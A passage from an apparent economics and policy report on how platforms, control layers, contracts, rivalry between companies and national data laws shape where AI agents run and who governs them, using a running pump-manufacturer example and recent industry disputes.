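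In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) point out that language models let two agents communicate without a fixed script, but the companies that supply the agents may still restrict whom they can deal with. They contrast closed "agentic walled gardens" with an open "web of agents", in which any agent can join and deal with any other.

Meta built an early example of the closed kind. In March 2025 it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free basic service agents that only users of Meta's own platforms could reach. Rothschild and colleagues expect companies with popular assistants or operating systems to be well placed to build larger versions.

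| | Closed platform | Open web of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | The owner can filter out poor or fraudulent agents, make good ones easier to find, and insure users against mistakes | More competition and innovation, with wide access for businesses and consumers |
| Costs | A few owners can take large profits and limit competition; one person's work and home assistants may be unable to coordinate | Companies and governments must agree on standards, and participants need reliable ways to find, trust and secure agents |

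Rothschild and colleagues all work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft could own a closed platform, but they discuss the drawbacks of such a platform fully. They describe scenarios without estimating which is more likely.

The open web could also concentrate. A buyer's agent needs help choosing among thousands of sellers, and Rothschild and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant search service might emerge and sell places in its rankings. They also think intermediaries would remain useful for insurance and disputes, although easy switching would limit their fees.

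A closed platform also needn't host the agents it admits, just as an app store doesn't run the servers behind its apps. Much of the platform's value to those who accept its terms comes from checking that a supplier is genuine, that its agent works, and that someone will pay if it fails. If buyers could check these things themselves, they would have less reason to accept the platform's terms.

### Whether switching costs protect hosts

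Hosts could keep their customers simply because leaving is expensive. Burnat and Davidson draw on two standard results about switching costs, that firms gain market power over customers who cannot easily leave, and that they tend to invest in winning customers first and profit from them later.

Catalini and colleagues argue that agents will remove much of this protection. Customers usually stay with a bank or a payroll system because leaving takes work, such as moving old records, redirecting payments and rebuilding settings. These tasks have clear tests of success. An agent could translate the records into the new format and run both systems side by side until their results match. But it couldn't export context that the old provider keeps to itself, or make counterparties move too.

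Coding agents are a real test of the first part of this argument. Codex includes an importer for Claude Code, its rival from Anthropic. The importer finds Claude Code's session files on the user's disk, converts them to Codex's format, records what it has imported and offers to translate the user's settings. Barbaste and colleagues found similar borrowing in other coding agents. OpenCode searches Claude Code's folders for skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, and can use them unchanged. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI as interchangeable parts of its system.

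These cases support Catalini and colleagues on routine migration work, but coding agents are easy to move because they keep much of their state in ordinary files on the user's machine, where a competitor's software can read them. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the session log on Anthropic's side, so an importer could use it only if Anthropic released it. Barbaste and colleagues compared source code and did not run benchmarks, so they show that the importer exists but not how well an agent works after the move.

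The remaining obstacle to the pump manufacturer leaving cloud A would be renewing its suppliers' approvals. Software could move its order history and instructions. But if the Indian supplier had approved an identity that cloud A issued, it would have to approve a new one before the agent could place another order. A phone call could settle this with one supplier, but a manufacturer with 400 suppliers would have to plan and manage it as a project.

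In the two-host model, switching costs slow changes in market share in both directions. If switching is so troublesome that only a fifth of operators reconsider their host each year, then with b/t at 0.5 and no compatibility, A's 60% share falls to 59% in the first year, compared with 55% under free switching. With b/t at 2, its share rises to 62% instead of 70%. Switching costs therefore protect a leader whose advantage is fading, as well as a small host facing a leader whose advantage is growing. If agents make migration easy while network effects are strong and compatibility is low, the market will tip faster. Session importers favour a spread of hosts only where customers' needs differ enough to keep several hosts in business.

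High switching costs can also affect how closely customers check their suppliers. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor deciding how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer deciding how much to monitor the vendor's system. Evidence of a fault is useful only to a customer that can leave or obtain compensation, so they divide the value of recourse by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost.

In the paper's worked example, cutting the switching cost s from 9 to 1 raises the customer's monitoring from 0.03 to 0.10 and the vendor's prevention effort from 0.23 to 0.33. The probability of harm falls from 37% to 27%. Adding strong independent audits at the lower switching cost eliminates the harm, and the customer does no monitoring. These numbers come from chosen parameters and do not estimate any real market. The mechanism is plausible for agent hosting, though, because a manufacturer that can't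 leave cloud A gains less from proof that cloud A ran the wrong software.

### Control layers that reach across clouds

Even if operators keep several hosts, they may want one control layer for all their agents. Some products only list agents that run elsewhere, while others can block those agents' actions. The marketing often doesn't make clear which of these a product does.

Microsoft's Agent 365, whose registry links to four outside platforms, does some of both. Microsoft asks customers connecting Amazon Bedrock for a key that can list, read, run and delete agents. For Google's Vertex AI, it requires at least permission to list, read and delete them. Neither set of minimum permissions allows Microsoft to edit an agent, such as by removing one of its tools. CMOtech reported that the connection offered discovery and an inventory at the preview stage, and that starting, stopping and deleting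 agents were expected to follow. Microsoft has left scheduled updates to a later release, so the inventory may be missing agents created since the last update.

Finer control requires changes to the agent itself. Customers can apply Microsoft's policies to an outside agent's use of Microsoft 365 data and services once they have registered the agent and integrated it with the Agent 365 development kit. Microsoft can enforce these policies wherever the agent runs because it controls access to the customer's mail and documents. Microsoft's documentation does not describe the policies as covering what the agent does with a database on Amazon's cloud.

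AWS separates listing agents from enforcing rules on them. Its Agent Registry is a catalogue that automatically detects agents on AWS's own agent runtime and gateways, according to AWS (2026). Staff can add agents on other clouds by hand or from a web address. Colleagues can find an agent in the catalogue only after an administrator approves it. If the administrator later withdraws the record, it is removed from search, according to AWS's *Key capabilities*, but the withdrawal does not shut the agent down.

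Another product, the AgentCore Gateway, sits between agents and their tools and enforces the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how administrators write these rules in ordinary language, which AWS converts into its policy language, Cedar. The gateway checks each request against the rules before it lets the agent use a tool. Once a customer attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks everything they do not permit, according to AWS's security blog.

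This works on agents that AWS doesn't host, because the check happens outside the agent's code. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* reproduces an AWS design for assistants that include Claude Code and Cursor, both from other companies. The pump manufacturer could put its ordering tool behind the gateway and block orders above €50,000, whether the agent ran on AWS, on Google's cloud or in the factory. But the rule covers only requests that pass through the gateway. If the agent also had a password for the supplier's website, it could place an order above the limit there.

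The evidence on Google, Salesforce and IBM comes from analysts and is less detailed. Gartner reports that Google has an agent registry, an identity service and a gateway, but that identity, policy enforcement and control of an agent's life cycle remain centred in Google Cloud. In *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, the GlobalData analyst Dunlap describes IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and Salesforce's Agent Fabric as layers meant to govern agents from any vendor.

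| Control layer | Agents hosted elsewhere | Enforcement on those agents |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Imports lists from four outside platforms | Controls access to Microsoft 365 after integration; otherwise limited to actions the outside platform supports |
| AWS Agent Registry | Lists them from manual or web-address records | None through the catalogue; approval affects only discovery |
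| AWS AgentCore Gateway | Accepts their requests for tools | Allows or blocks each request that passes through it |
| Google's agent platform | Can use data in other clouds | Centred in Google Cloud, according to Gartner |
| IBM watsonx Orchestrate | Supports agents built with several outside frameworks | IBM promises consistent policies, as Dunlap reports |
| Salesforce Agent Fabric | Aims to cover other vendors' agents | Includes a trust and data-security layer, as Dunlap reports |

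IBM supports outside frameworks, but a framework is a set of tools for building an agent, not a place to run it. An agent built with an outside framework could still run on IBM's own machines. Dunlap also places Microsoft among the vendors that keep control within their own products. Microsoft's documentation shows that this claim is too strong for how Microsoft lists agents, but it fits how Microsoft enforces its policies.

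Databricks has tried another approach with Omnigent, an open-source program that manages other companies' coding agents. Omnigent inserts its checks into each agent's runtime through the vendor's extension points, and it blocks an action if the check cannot run. It can also switch a session from one vendor's runtime to another's partway through. Barbaste and colleagues found that Databricks had tested its claims about each agent's abilities live for only four main connections, and that the claims for the rest were best-effort descriptions. The approach also depends on vendors keeping those extension points open.

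### Control without hosting

Suppose four clouds each host a quarter of all agents, which gives hosting a concentration index of 2,500. If 70% of those agents take their permissions from one control layer and two competitors have 15% each, the index for control is 5,350, more than twice as high. The cloud company that owns the largest control layer could then block a supplier's agents on the three competing clouds as well as its own.

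The owner of a catalogue listing 70% of the world's agents would have this power only if the owner also controlled the agents' access to tools or held the keys to delete them.

Security staff want one set of rules and one log for their own company, but that doesn't give other companies a reason to choose the same product. Concentration across the whole market would need another cause, such as bundling with office software that most firms already use, or suppliers that accept only identities from a particular vendor. Dunlap observes that vendors have largely accepted common protocols for messages but kept the control layers above them proprietary. In the two-host model, that means low compatibility at the layer where permissions are set. Gartner doubts that any single vendor can govern agents across every environment and advises customers to add third-party tools.

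Registration can also become a condition for running an agent. In 2026 Microsoft replaced the interface customers used to register their agents. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through the old interface would stop working unless customers registered them again by 15 June. An operator that missed the deadline could have lost the use of its agent even if its machines, model and tools had stayed the same.

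## How contracts and rivalry between companies divide agent execution

A control layer can govern agents on several clouds only if the agents' operators accept it, and companies that trade with each other have good reasons to reject one that the other side runs. If the Indian supplier offered to run the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent alongside its own sales agent, the manufacturer would save some computing costs and avoid the work of connecting the two systems, but would probably refuse.

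### Why trading partners keep their agents apart

The purchasing agent holds information that the supplier should not see. If the manufacturer would pay up to €12 per bearing and the supplier would accept as little as €9, any price in between suits both. On an order of 10,000 bearings, they are bargaining over €30,000. The manufacturer's limit is part of the agent's instructions, so a supplier that operated the runtime could read it and hold out for €12.

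A supplier could gain from choosing the buyer's agent, even without reading any of the buyer's information. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people often do better in a negotiation if they send someone less desperate for a deal, and that an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human's. They also cite experiments in which AI agents differed widely in how well they negotiated. A supplier that controlled the buyer's agent could give it a weak model or tell it to close the deal quickly.

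The two companies also need separate records because either may be liable for a mistake. If the purchasing agent orders 100,000 bearings instead of 10,000, the manufacturer may have to pay for them, so it wants to set the agent's limits and keep its own log. If the supplier ran both agents, it would also produce the evidence for both sides of any dispute over the order.

Bargaining power can override these objections. A carmaker could tell its small suppliers to run their sales agents on its platform or lose its business. But a supplier that sells to five carmakers might then need agents on five platforms, so powerful buyers could create several closed systems rather than one network.

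Existing contracts slow any change. If the manufacturer's 400 supply contracts each last three years and expire at an even rate, it can renegotiate about 133 of them a year without reopening any early. Until each contract is renegotiated, its old terms on confidentiality, audits and liability still apply.

The two companies can still rent machines from the same cloud, because each objects to control by the other, and cloud A is not a party to their deal.

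Companies can keep control and still reveal part of how their agents work. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's source code before acting. They cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that such programs can sustain cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player would normally betray the other. The manufacturer and supplier might therefore both gain from revealing the rules their agents follow on delivery promises, while hiding their price limits. Each would need proof that the other was running the code it had revealed.

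### Whether cheaper dealing removes the boundaries

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy what they need from one another. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a seller, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. A firm does a task itself when managing the work costs less than dealing with outsiders.

Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce transaction frictions substantially by researching products and checking prices on their own. If the manufacturer's agent can find a supplier, compare its terms and connect to its systems in an afternoon, the two firms can do business much more easily.

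Boundaries between companies remain even when they are cheap to cross, and by Coase's reasoning there may be more of them. Suppose a metal casting costs €8 to produce, whether in-house or at an outside foundry. Managing the work in-house adds €1 and dealing with the foundry adds €1.50, so the manufacturer makes its own castings. If agents cut the cost of dealing with the foundry to €0.50, the manufacturer will buy its castings instead, and work that one company controlled will involve two. But if agents also cut the cost of internal management to €0.30, the manufacturer will keep making its own. It is therefore unclear whether agents will make companies larger or smaller.

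Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's approach, emphasised a cost that faster searching does not remove. Some deals require one side to invest in something that has little value elsewhere. No contract can cover every future event, so the other side may later use a gap to demand better terms. Williamson expected firms to bring such deals under common ownership when the investment was specific enough to the deal. On this view, the manufacturer and a seller of standard bearings should remain separate companies, because each can find another partner. A company whose agents work on only one platform is in a weaker position.

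### A model of hold-up

Economists call this problem hold-up. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models it for developers who build agents on someone else's platform. They may invest in connections to suppliers, tests, permission settings and a record of completed tasks. The model has five stages:

1. The platform commits to how much of this work developers may take with them if they leave. This share, p, runs from 0 to 1. The platform also chooses how reliable the evidence about the work will be.
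2. A competing platform decides how much of an exported record it will accept.
3. Each developer chooses an amount to invest, e.
4. The first platform observes the investment and sets its fees. It could not promise them earlier because computing costs, demand and safety problems may change.
5. Each developer stays, leaves or, if the rules permit, uses both platforms.

A developer who leaves can earn r(p)e elsewhere, where r(p) is the return on each unit of investment and rises with p. In stage 4, the platform can therefore raise its fees until staying is worth exactly r(p)e. Developers foresee this when they invest. If investing costs them ce²/2, they choose e to maximise

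r(p)e − ce²/2.

One more unit of investment returns r(p) and costs ce, so they stop where the two are equal:

e = r(p)/c.

With c = 1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 triples investment, from 0.2 to 0.6. The platform has to leave developers a larger share, but the total to be shared also grows.

A simplified example (not Xie's) shows how this can benefit the platform. Suppose each unit of investment brings in revenue of 1, exporting records costs nothing and c = 1. The platform keeps (1 − r)e.

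| Outside return r | Investment e | Developer's profit | Platform's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.495 |

The platform's profit is highest at r = 0.5. At a lower r, developers could take less with them and would invest too little for the platform's larger share to compensate. Combined profit keeps rising until r reaches 1, so the platform allows less exit than would maximise combined profit.

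In the full model, the platform profits from making exit slightly easier when developers' extra investment brings in more revenue than the platform loses through higher returns to developers on all their investment, export costs, business lost to competitors and harm from misleading records. Easier exit is most likely to be profitable for agents that make other agents more useful. A payment agent may earn little by itself but let a purchasing agent complete its orders. The platform prefers to stay closed if developers would invest little more, or if they could already take most of the value with them. Partial and full portability are also possible outcomes.

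Better verification affects this choice in two opposing ways. It reduces the harm from false, outdated or unauthorised records, which makes exit safer to allow. It also makes the competing platform more willing to accept records, which gives developers a better alternative, so the first platform must leave them more money. Easier acceptance also encourages investment, but if the added payments and lost business are large enough, the first platform will allow less exit as verification improves.

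Rival platforms may also each wait for the other to act first, even if both would gain from moving together. A platform gains nothing by exporting records that no competitor accepts, or by preparing to accept records that nobody exports. An agreement to recognise each other's records could break this stalemate.

The platform could instead promise not to raise its fees. This also protects developers, but it prevents the platform from responding to higher computing costs or sending less work to an agent that has become unsafe. Platforms sometimes need to change their terms. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working on the same day. Customers lose that investment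 whether OpenAI is exploiting its position or retiring old products.

Xie's model is theoretical, and its numerical examples use chosen parameters rather than market data. In one example, the platform sets p at 0.42, below the social optimum, but if duplication or security costs were large enough, the platform could allow too much exit instead. The main model also leaves out price competition between similar platforms, which might restrain fees even without a right to export records.

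### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that offers agents built on models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns the model maker xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI refused to supply future models to Cursor. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms, saying that Elon Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts. It also wanted to make sure that customers used its upcoming model, Astra, within its terms.

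Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models, so in the terms of Xie's model its outside return was high. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and the figure does not measure how much the affected users valued those models. But Anthropic also promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports.

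OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both teams. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

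The two companies were competitors, and their leaders had spent the year in court. They still agreed on terms for one to run its models in the other's product, though their rivalry made the supply contract fragile.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon is in a dispute with Perplexity because it does not want its store to serve Perplexity's agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

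Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. A district court barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the appeals court found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court limited this conclusion to the evidence before it.

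The result therefore depended partly on where the software ran. An agent that ran entirely on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there would be harder to defend on the same reasoning.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the court. A federal judge has since dismissed parts of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026).

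Amazon has also used technical blocks. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and took data from their accounts. Amazon also complained that agents bypassed the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse could not see people's passwords or payment methods.

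Better evidence could settle some of these complaints. Muse could present a signed identity, and Meta could let an outside auditor check how it stores passwords. But no proof about Muse would resolve the complaint about personalised pages, because Amazon wants customers to see those pages. Amazon also insists that a store may refuse to deal with agents entirely. If every agent carried a reliable identity, Amazon could more easily admit the agents it trusted, but it could also block competitors' agents more accurately.

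### Using several hosts

Multihoming, the use of several competing hosts or platforms at once, protects an operator against a cutoff or a sudden price rise. Whether a backup host is worth having depends on the chance of losing the main one in a given year, q, the loss this would cause without a backup, L, and the yearly cost of keeping the backup ready, m. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, it pays when

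qL > m.

Suppose losing its main host would cost the pump manufacturer €500,000 in delayed orders, and a backup costs €40,000 a year. The backup is worth keeping if the chance of losing the main host in a given year is above 8%.

Besides paying rent for a backup, the manufacturer would have to maintain two sets of connections and permissions, secure two copies of its data and test the agent in both places. Even changing models within one company's range can require work. TecAdmin warns that one of OpenAI's recommended replacements, GPT-6.1 Terra, lacks a reasoning setting that GPT-5 accepted and supports tools only through a particular interface. Most programs need only a new model name, but a company has to test its agent to find out whether it needs more.

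Multihoming gave Cursor's users some protection. According to International Business Times Australia, they could have used OpenAI's models after the cutoff with their own access keys, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that some of the tool's most convenient features work only when Cursor supplies the model, so users relying on a personal key would have lost them. A company that uses OpenAI's models through two clouds still depends on OpenAI.

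Keeping a second host is probably not worth the extra work for many operators, which may be why the median application in the OpenRouter logs used only one model. Large companies are more likely to keep a second host because they have more to lose and can spread the cost over many agents.

### Acquisitions and exclusive supply

Companies can also end a commercial division by buying the other company. SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April 2026 that gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. After the purchase, SpaceX owned a popular agent runtime, the Grok models and the Colossus computing cluster. A developer who uses Grok in Grok Build may now depend on SpaceX for all three.

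An acquisition, or even the prospect of one, can also drive away a company's other suppliers. OpenAI's notice to Cursor followed the change of owner, and Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. An acquisition can therefore put more parts of an agent under one owner while reducing the choice of models.

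The chip maker Nvidia is in a different position from a model laboratory. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and data. Nvidia could use the site to favour models that run best on its chips, or hosts that buy those chips. But it also has a reason to keep its promise, because wider use of open-weight models would increase demand for chips. Developers could still do fairly well if they left, because they can copy their model files to another site, although a model's reputation and links to other projects would be harder to move. The purchase gives Nvidia influence over how people find and distribute models, but it does not put the agents that use those models on Nvidia's machines.

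Exclusive supply can have some of the same effects as a purchase. If a laboratory offered its best model through only one cloud, every operator that wanted the model would have to run that part of its agent there, though it could keep the runtime, tools and records elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, now sells its most capable models through a competitor's product, Grok Build. This is only one agreement, and other laboratories may not do the same, but wide distribution brings in customers that an exclusive deal would turn away.

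### Which divisions are likely to last

The division between trading partners looks the most likely to last. Agents can make it cheaper to find a supplier and write a contract, but firms still have reasons to keep their price limits secret and hold separate records. They will probably continue to set their own agents' permissions, even if they agree on common rules for particular deals.

A store's refusal to admit outside agents is less certain to last. Amazon can afford the sales it loses by blocking Muse as long as most customers visit its pages themselves. If agents brought a large share of orders, blocking them would lose Amazon more sales, and a smaller shop might admit them much sooner. Courts could also limit what Amazon can forbid in its terms.

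Cutoffs between competing AI companies seem least likely to last when both sides earn money from the connection. OpenAI reversed its decision on Cursor after about three months. Such disputes may still be common, since companies can reopen a contract after a change of owner or the release of a new model. This gives operators a reason to keep a second supplier.

Most of these divisions separate permissions and records, and few require separate machines. The large clouds could therefore host a growing share of agents even if companies keep their permissions and records separate. A retailer that competes with Amazon's store, however, has a reason to keep its agents off Amazon's cloud. Proof that AWS could not read the retailer's data would weaken that reason, but the retailer would still be paying a competitor.

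## How national law divides agent execution

The pump manufacturer and cloud A can renegotiate their contract, but they cannot waive the laws of the countries where they do business. Those laws raise three questions that people often merge: where the data are stored and processed, who runs the system, and which states can compel the operator to hand over data or stop serving a customer. Saying that an agent runs in Frankfurt, for example, answers only the first.

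### Three questions about one purchase

Suppose clouds A and B are both American companies, and the Indian supplier's sales agent runs in Mumbai. The payment company is European and uses an Indian partner to pay the supplier.

| Part of the purchase | Where the data are | Who runs the system | Who can compel that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent and its model | Frankfurt | Cloud A, for the manufacturer | Germany, and the United States because cloud A is American |
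| Sales agent | Mumbai | Cloud B, for the supplier | India, and the United States because cloud B is American |
| Payment | The EU and India | The payment company and its Indian partner | Each company's home state, and possibly other states where it does business |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that its agent's data never leave Germany, while a US court could still order cloud A to produce them.

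Most of the laws that answer these questions concern data and companies, and date from before agents were common. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), which draws on interviews with people at AI laboratories, technology companies and research organisations, lists cross-border disputes among five governance issues that remain contested.

### European limits on transfers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. In the agent's log, this restriction covers the name of the manager who approved the order and the email addresses of the supplier's staff, but not the manufacturer's price limit.

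Under Articles 45 and 46 of the GDPR, a company may send personal data to a country if the European Commission has found that country's data protection adequate, or if the company uses safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses. The Commission has made no such finding for India, so if the purchasing agent's message includes the manager's name, the manufacturer needs those safeguards or one of the narrow exceptions in Article 49.

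An agent makes compliance harder because it chooses its tools as it works, so nobody can list every transfer in advance. The manufacturer could limit the agent to tools in approved countries, or have the runtime remove names before a message leaves. Either way, the log should record where each request went.

Opening a file from abroad can also count as a transfer, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. So if Cloud A's support engineers in Seattle read a log stored in Frankfurt, that could be a transfer.

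The legal basis for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States has been unstable. In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that many companies relied on. In 2023 the Commission approved a replacement, which covers American companies that sign up to its rules. The EU's General Court upheld the replacement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

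In *AI is no longer borderless*, Rusic claims that companies adapted faster to *Schrems II* if they had separated data retrieval from running the model, because they could move the model to their own premises without redesigning the rest. He names no such company and runs deepset, which sells software for building AI systems this way. Still, the claim is plausible for agents because their parts can run on different hosts.

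Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers, wherever they are based, that put an AI system on the EU market, and it can cover foreign companies if people use the system's output in the EU. This is evidence against Rusic's further claim that duties under the Act vary with the place of processing. Moving an agent to Virginia would raise questions about data transfers but would not take the agent outside the Act.

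### Orders for data held abroad

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails that it stored in Dublin. The dispute reached the Supreme Court before Congress settled it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. The Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

Investigators need the appropriate legal order to obtain European data. For the contents of a customer's files, this is usually a judge's warrant based on evidence of a crime. Storing the data in Frankfurt is no defence if cloud A can retrieve it. An order could cover the agent's prompts, its memory and its log of tool calls.

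The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt the data it stores. The manufacturer can therefore protect old logs by encrypting them with keys that cloud A does not hold. A running agent's data is harder to protect this way because the runtime and the model need readable text.

European law, by contrast, restricts when companies can hand data to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't enough by itself to justify a transfer of personal data. The order must rest on an international agreement, or the company must find another legal ground for the transfer. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, a newer law on access to data, covers non-personal data held in the EU, which would include the manufacturer's price limits. It requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data in breach of European law.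 Cloud A could therefore receive an American order that it can't obey without breaking a European rule.

The EU claims a similar power. Since August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order service providers active in the EU to produce data in criminal cases, wherever they store it. Running an agent without American companies would still leave its data open to European orders.

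### China and India

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a new supplier in China. China's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows exempt trade data from special procedures if the data contain no personal information and no "important data", a category tied to national security and the public interest. The supplier's agent could therefore send prices, quantities and delivery dates to Germany without special approval.

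Rules for personal information depend mainly on how many people it covers. A company that sends non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year is normally exempt. Between 100,000 and one million people, it needs a standard contract or a certificate. Above one million, it must pass a government security assessment. A bearing maker would probably stay below the lowest threshold, but a shopping platform's agents could easily exceed it.

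The supplier's logs would be harder to obtain after a dispute. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the bearings arrived late and a German court demanded the sales agent's log, the supplier would need permission from the Chinese authorities to hand it over, even if the log contained no personal data.

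China also regulates what a public-facing agent may be built on. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems a company uses only internally. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The manufacturer might therefore use different models for its customer-service agent in Germany and China, and would need to test how the agent behaves with each.

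India has a much stricter rule for payment data than for personal data in general. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India told payment system operators to store their payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. For a cross-border payment, they may also keep a copy of the Indian part abroad. An agent handling a domestic Indian payment could run in Frankfurt, but storing the payment details in its long-term memory there could break the rule.

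Section 16 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows companies to transfer personal data abroad, except to countries that the government restricts. This is more permissive than Rusic suggests by listing the Act among the laws that constrain where companies can run AI. Rules issued in 2025 also allow the government to require designated large data holders to keep specified data in India.

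### Export controls and providers' own restrictions

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the thresholds several times. These controls affect where a host can run large models, but matter much less for runtimes, which do not need such chips.

The US Entity List names firms that companies need a licence to supply with goods or technology covered by US export rules. Rusic recalls that companies active in both the US and China had to check their AI systems in a hurry after the Commerce Department listed several Chinese AI firms. The list restricts what others may supply to those firms, so by itself it does not stop a German company from using a listed firm's open-weight model.

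AI laboratories add restrictions of their own. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under such a policy, the pump manufacturer's agent could lose access to a model if a Chinese group bought 51% of the manufacturer, even if all the machines involved stayed where they were. To enforce the policy, the laboratory would need evidence of who owns the customer.

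### What a sovereign cloud changes

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about foreign control. The label has no single legal meaning, and these services can differ from standard ones in where they run, who staffs them, who owns them, or some combination of these.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. According to AWS, German companies run it with staff based in the EU, it has its own identity and billing systems, and it can keep working if it loses contact with the rest of AWS. Amazon still owns it. OVHcloud is a French company that runs its own data centres.

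| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | OVHcloud in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Germany | France and other EU countries |
| Who runs it | German subsidiaries of Amazon | A French company |
| Who can compel it | German and EU authorities; US courts could still order Amazon to produce data within its control | French and EU authorities; other countries where it does business may also try |
| Remaining dependence | Amazon's ownership and software | Outside suppliers of chips and software |

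If the manufacturer moved from cloud A's ordinary Frankfurt region to a sovereign service like AWS's, the location would stay the same. Routine access from the United States would become less likely, and separate staff and systems might strengthen an argument that the parent company does not control the data. An American court would decide whether it does, based on the facts. In June 2025 Microsoft France's head of legal affairs told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

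A European-owned cloud provider has no American parent company, but foreign authorities can still order it to hand over data. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to supply account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. The company argued that French law required the police to go through the French authorities. In September 2025 an Ontario court nevertheless refused to revoke the order.

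Disconnecting the system altogether goes further. Rusic reports that Microsoft has expanded its sovereign cloud to run AI models without an internet connection. A provider with no connection to the customer's machines would find it hard to read an agent's log or switch the agent off. But the purchasing agent could not contact the supplier, so the manufacturer would need a controlled link to send orders, and everything sent over that link would leave the protected system.

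A sovereign host also protects only the parts of the agent that it runs. If the runtime is at OVHcloud but calls a model on an American company's servers, that company receives the prompts. The manufacturer could avoid this by running an open-weight model at OVHcloud too, if one is good enough for the job.

### The right to leave a cloud

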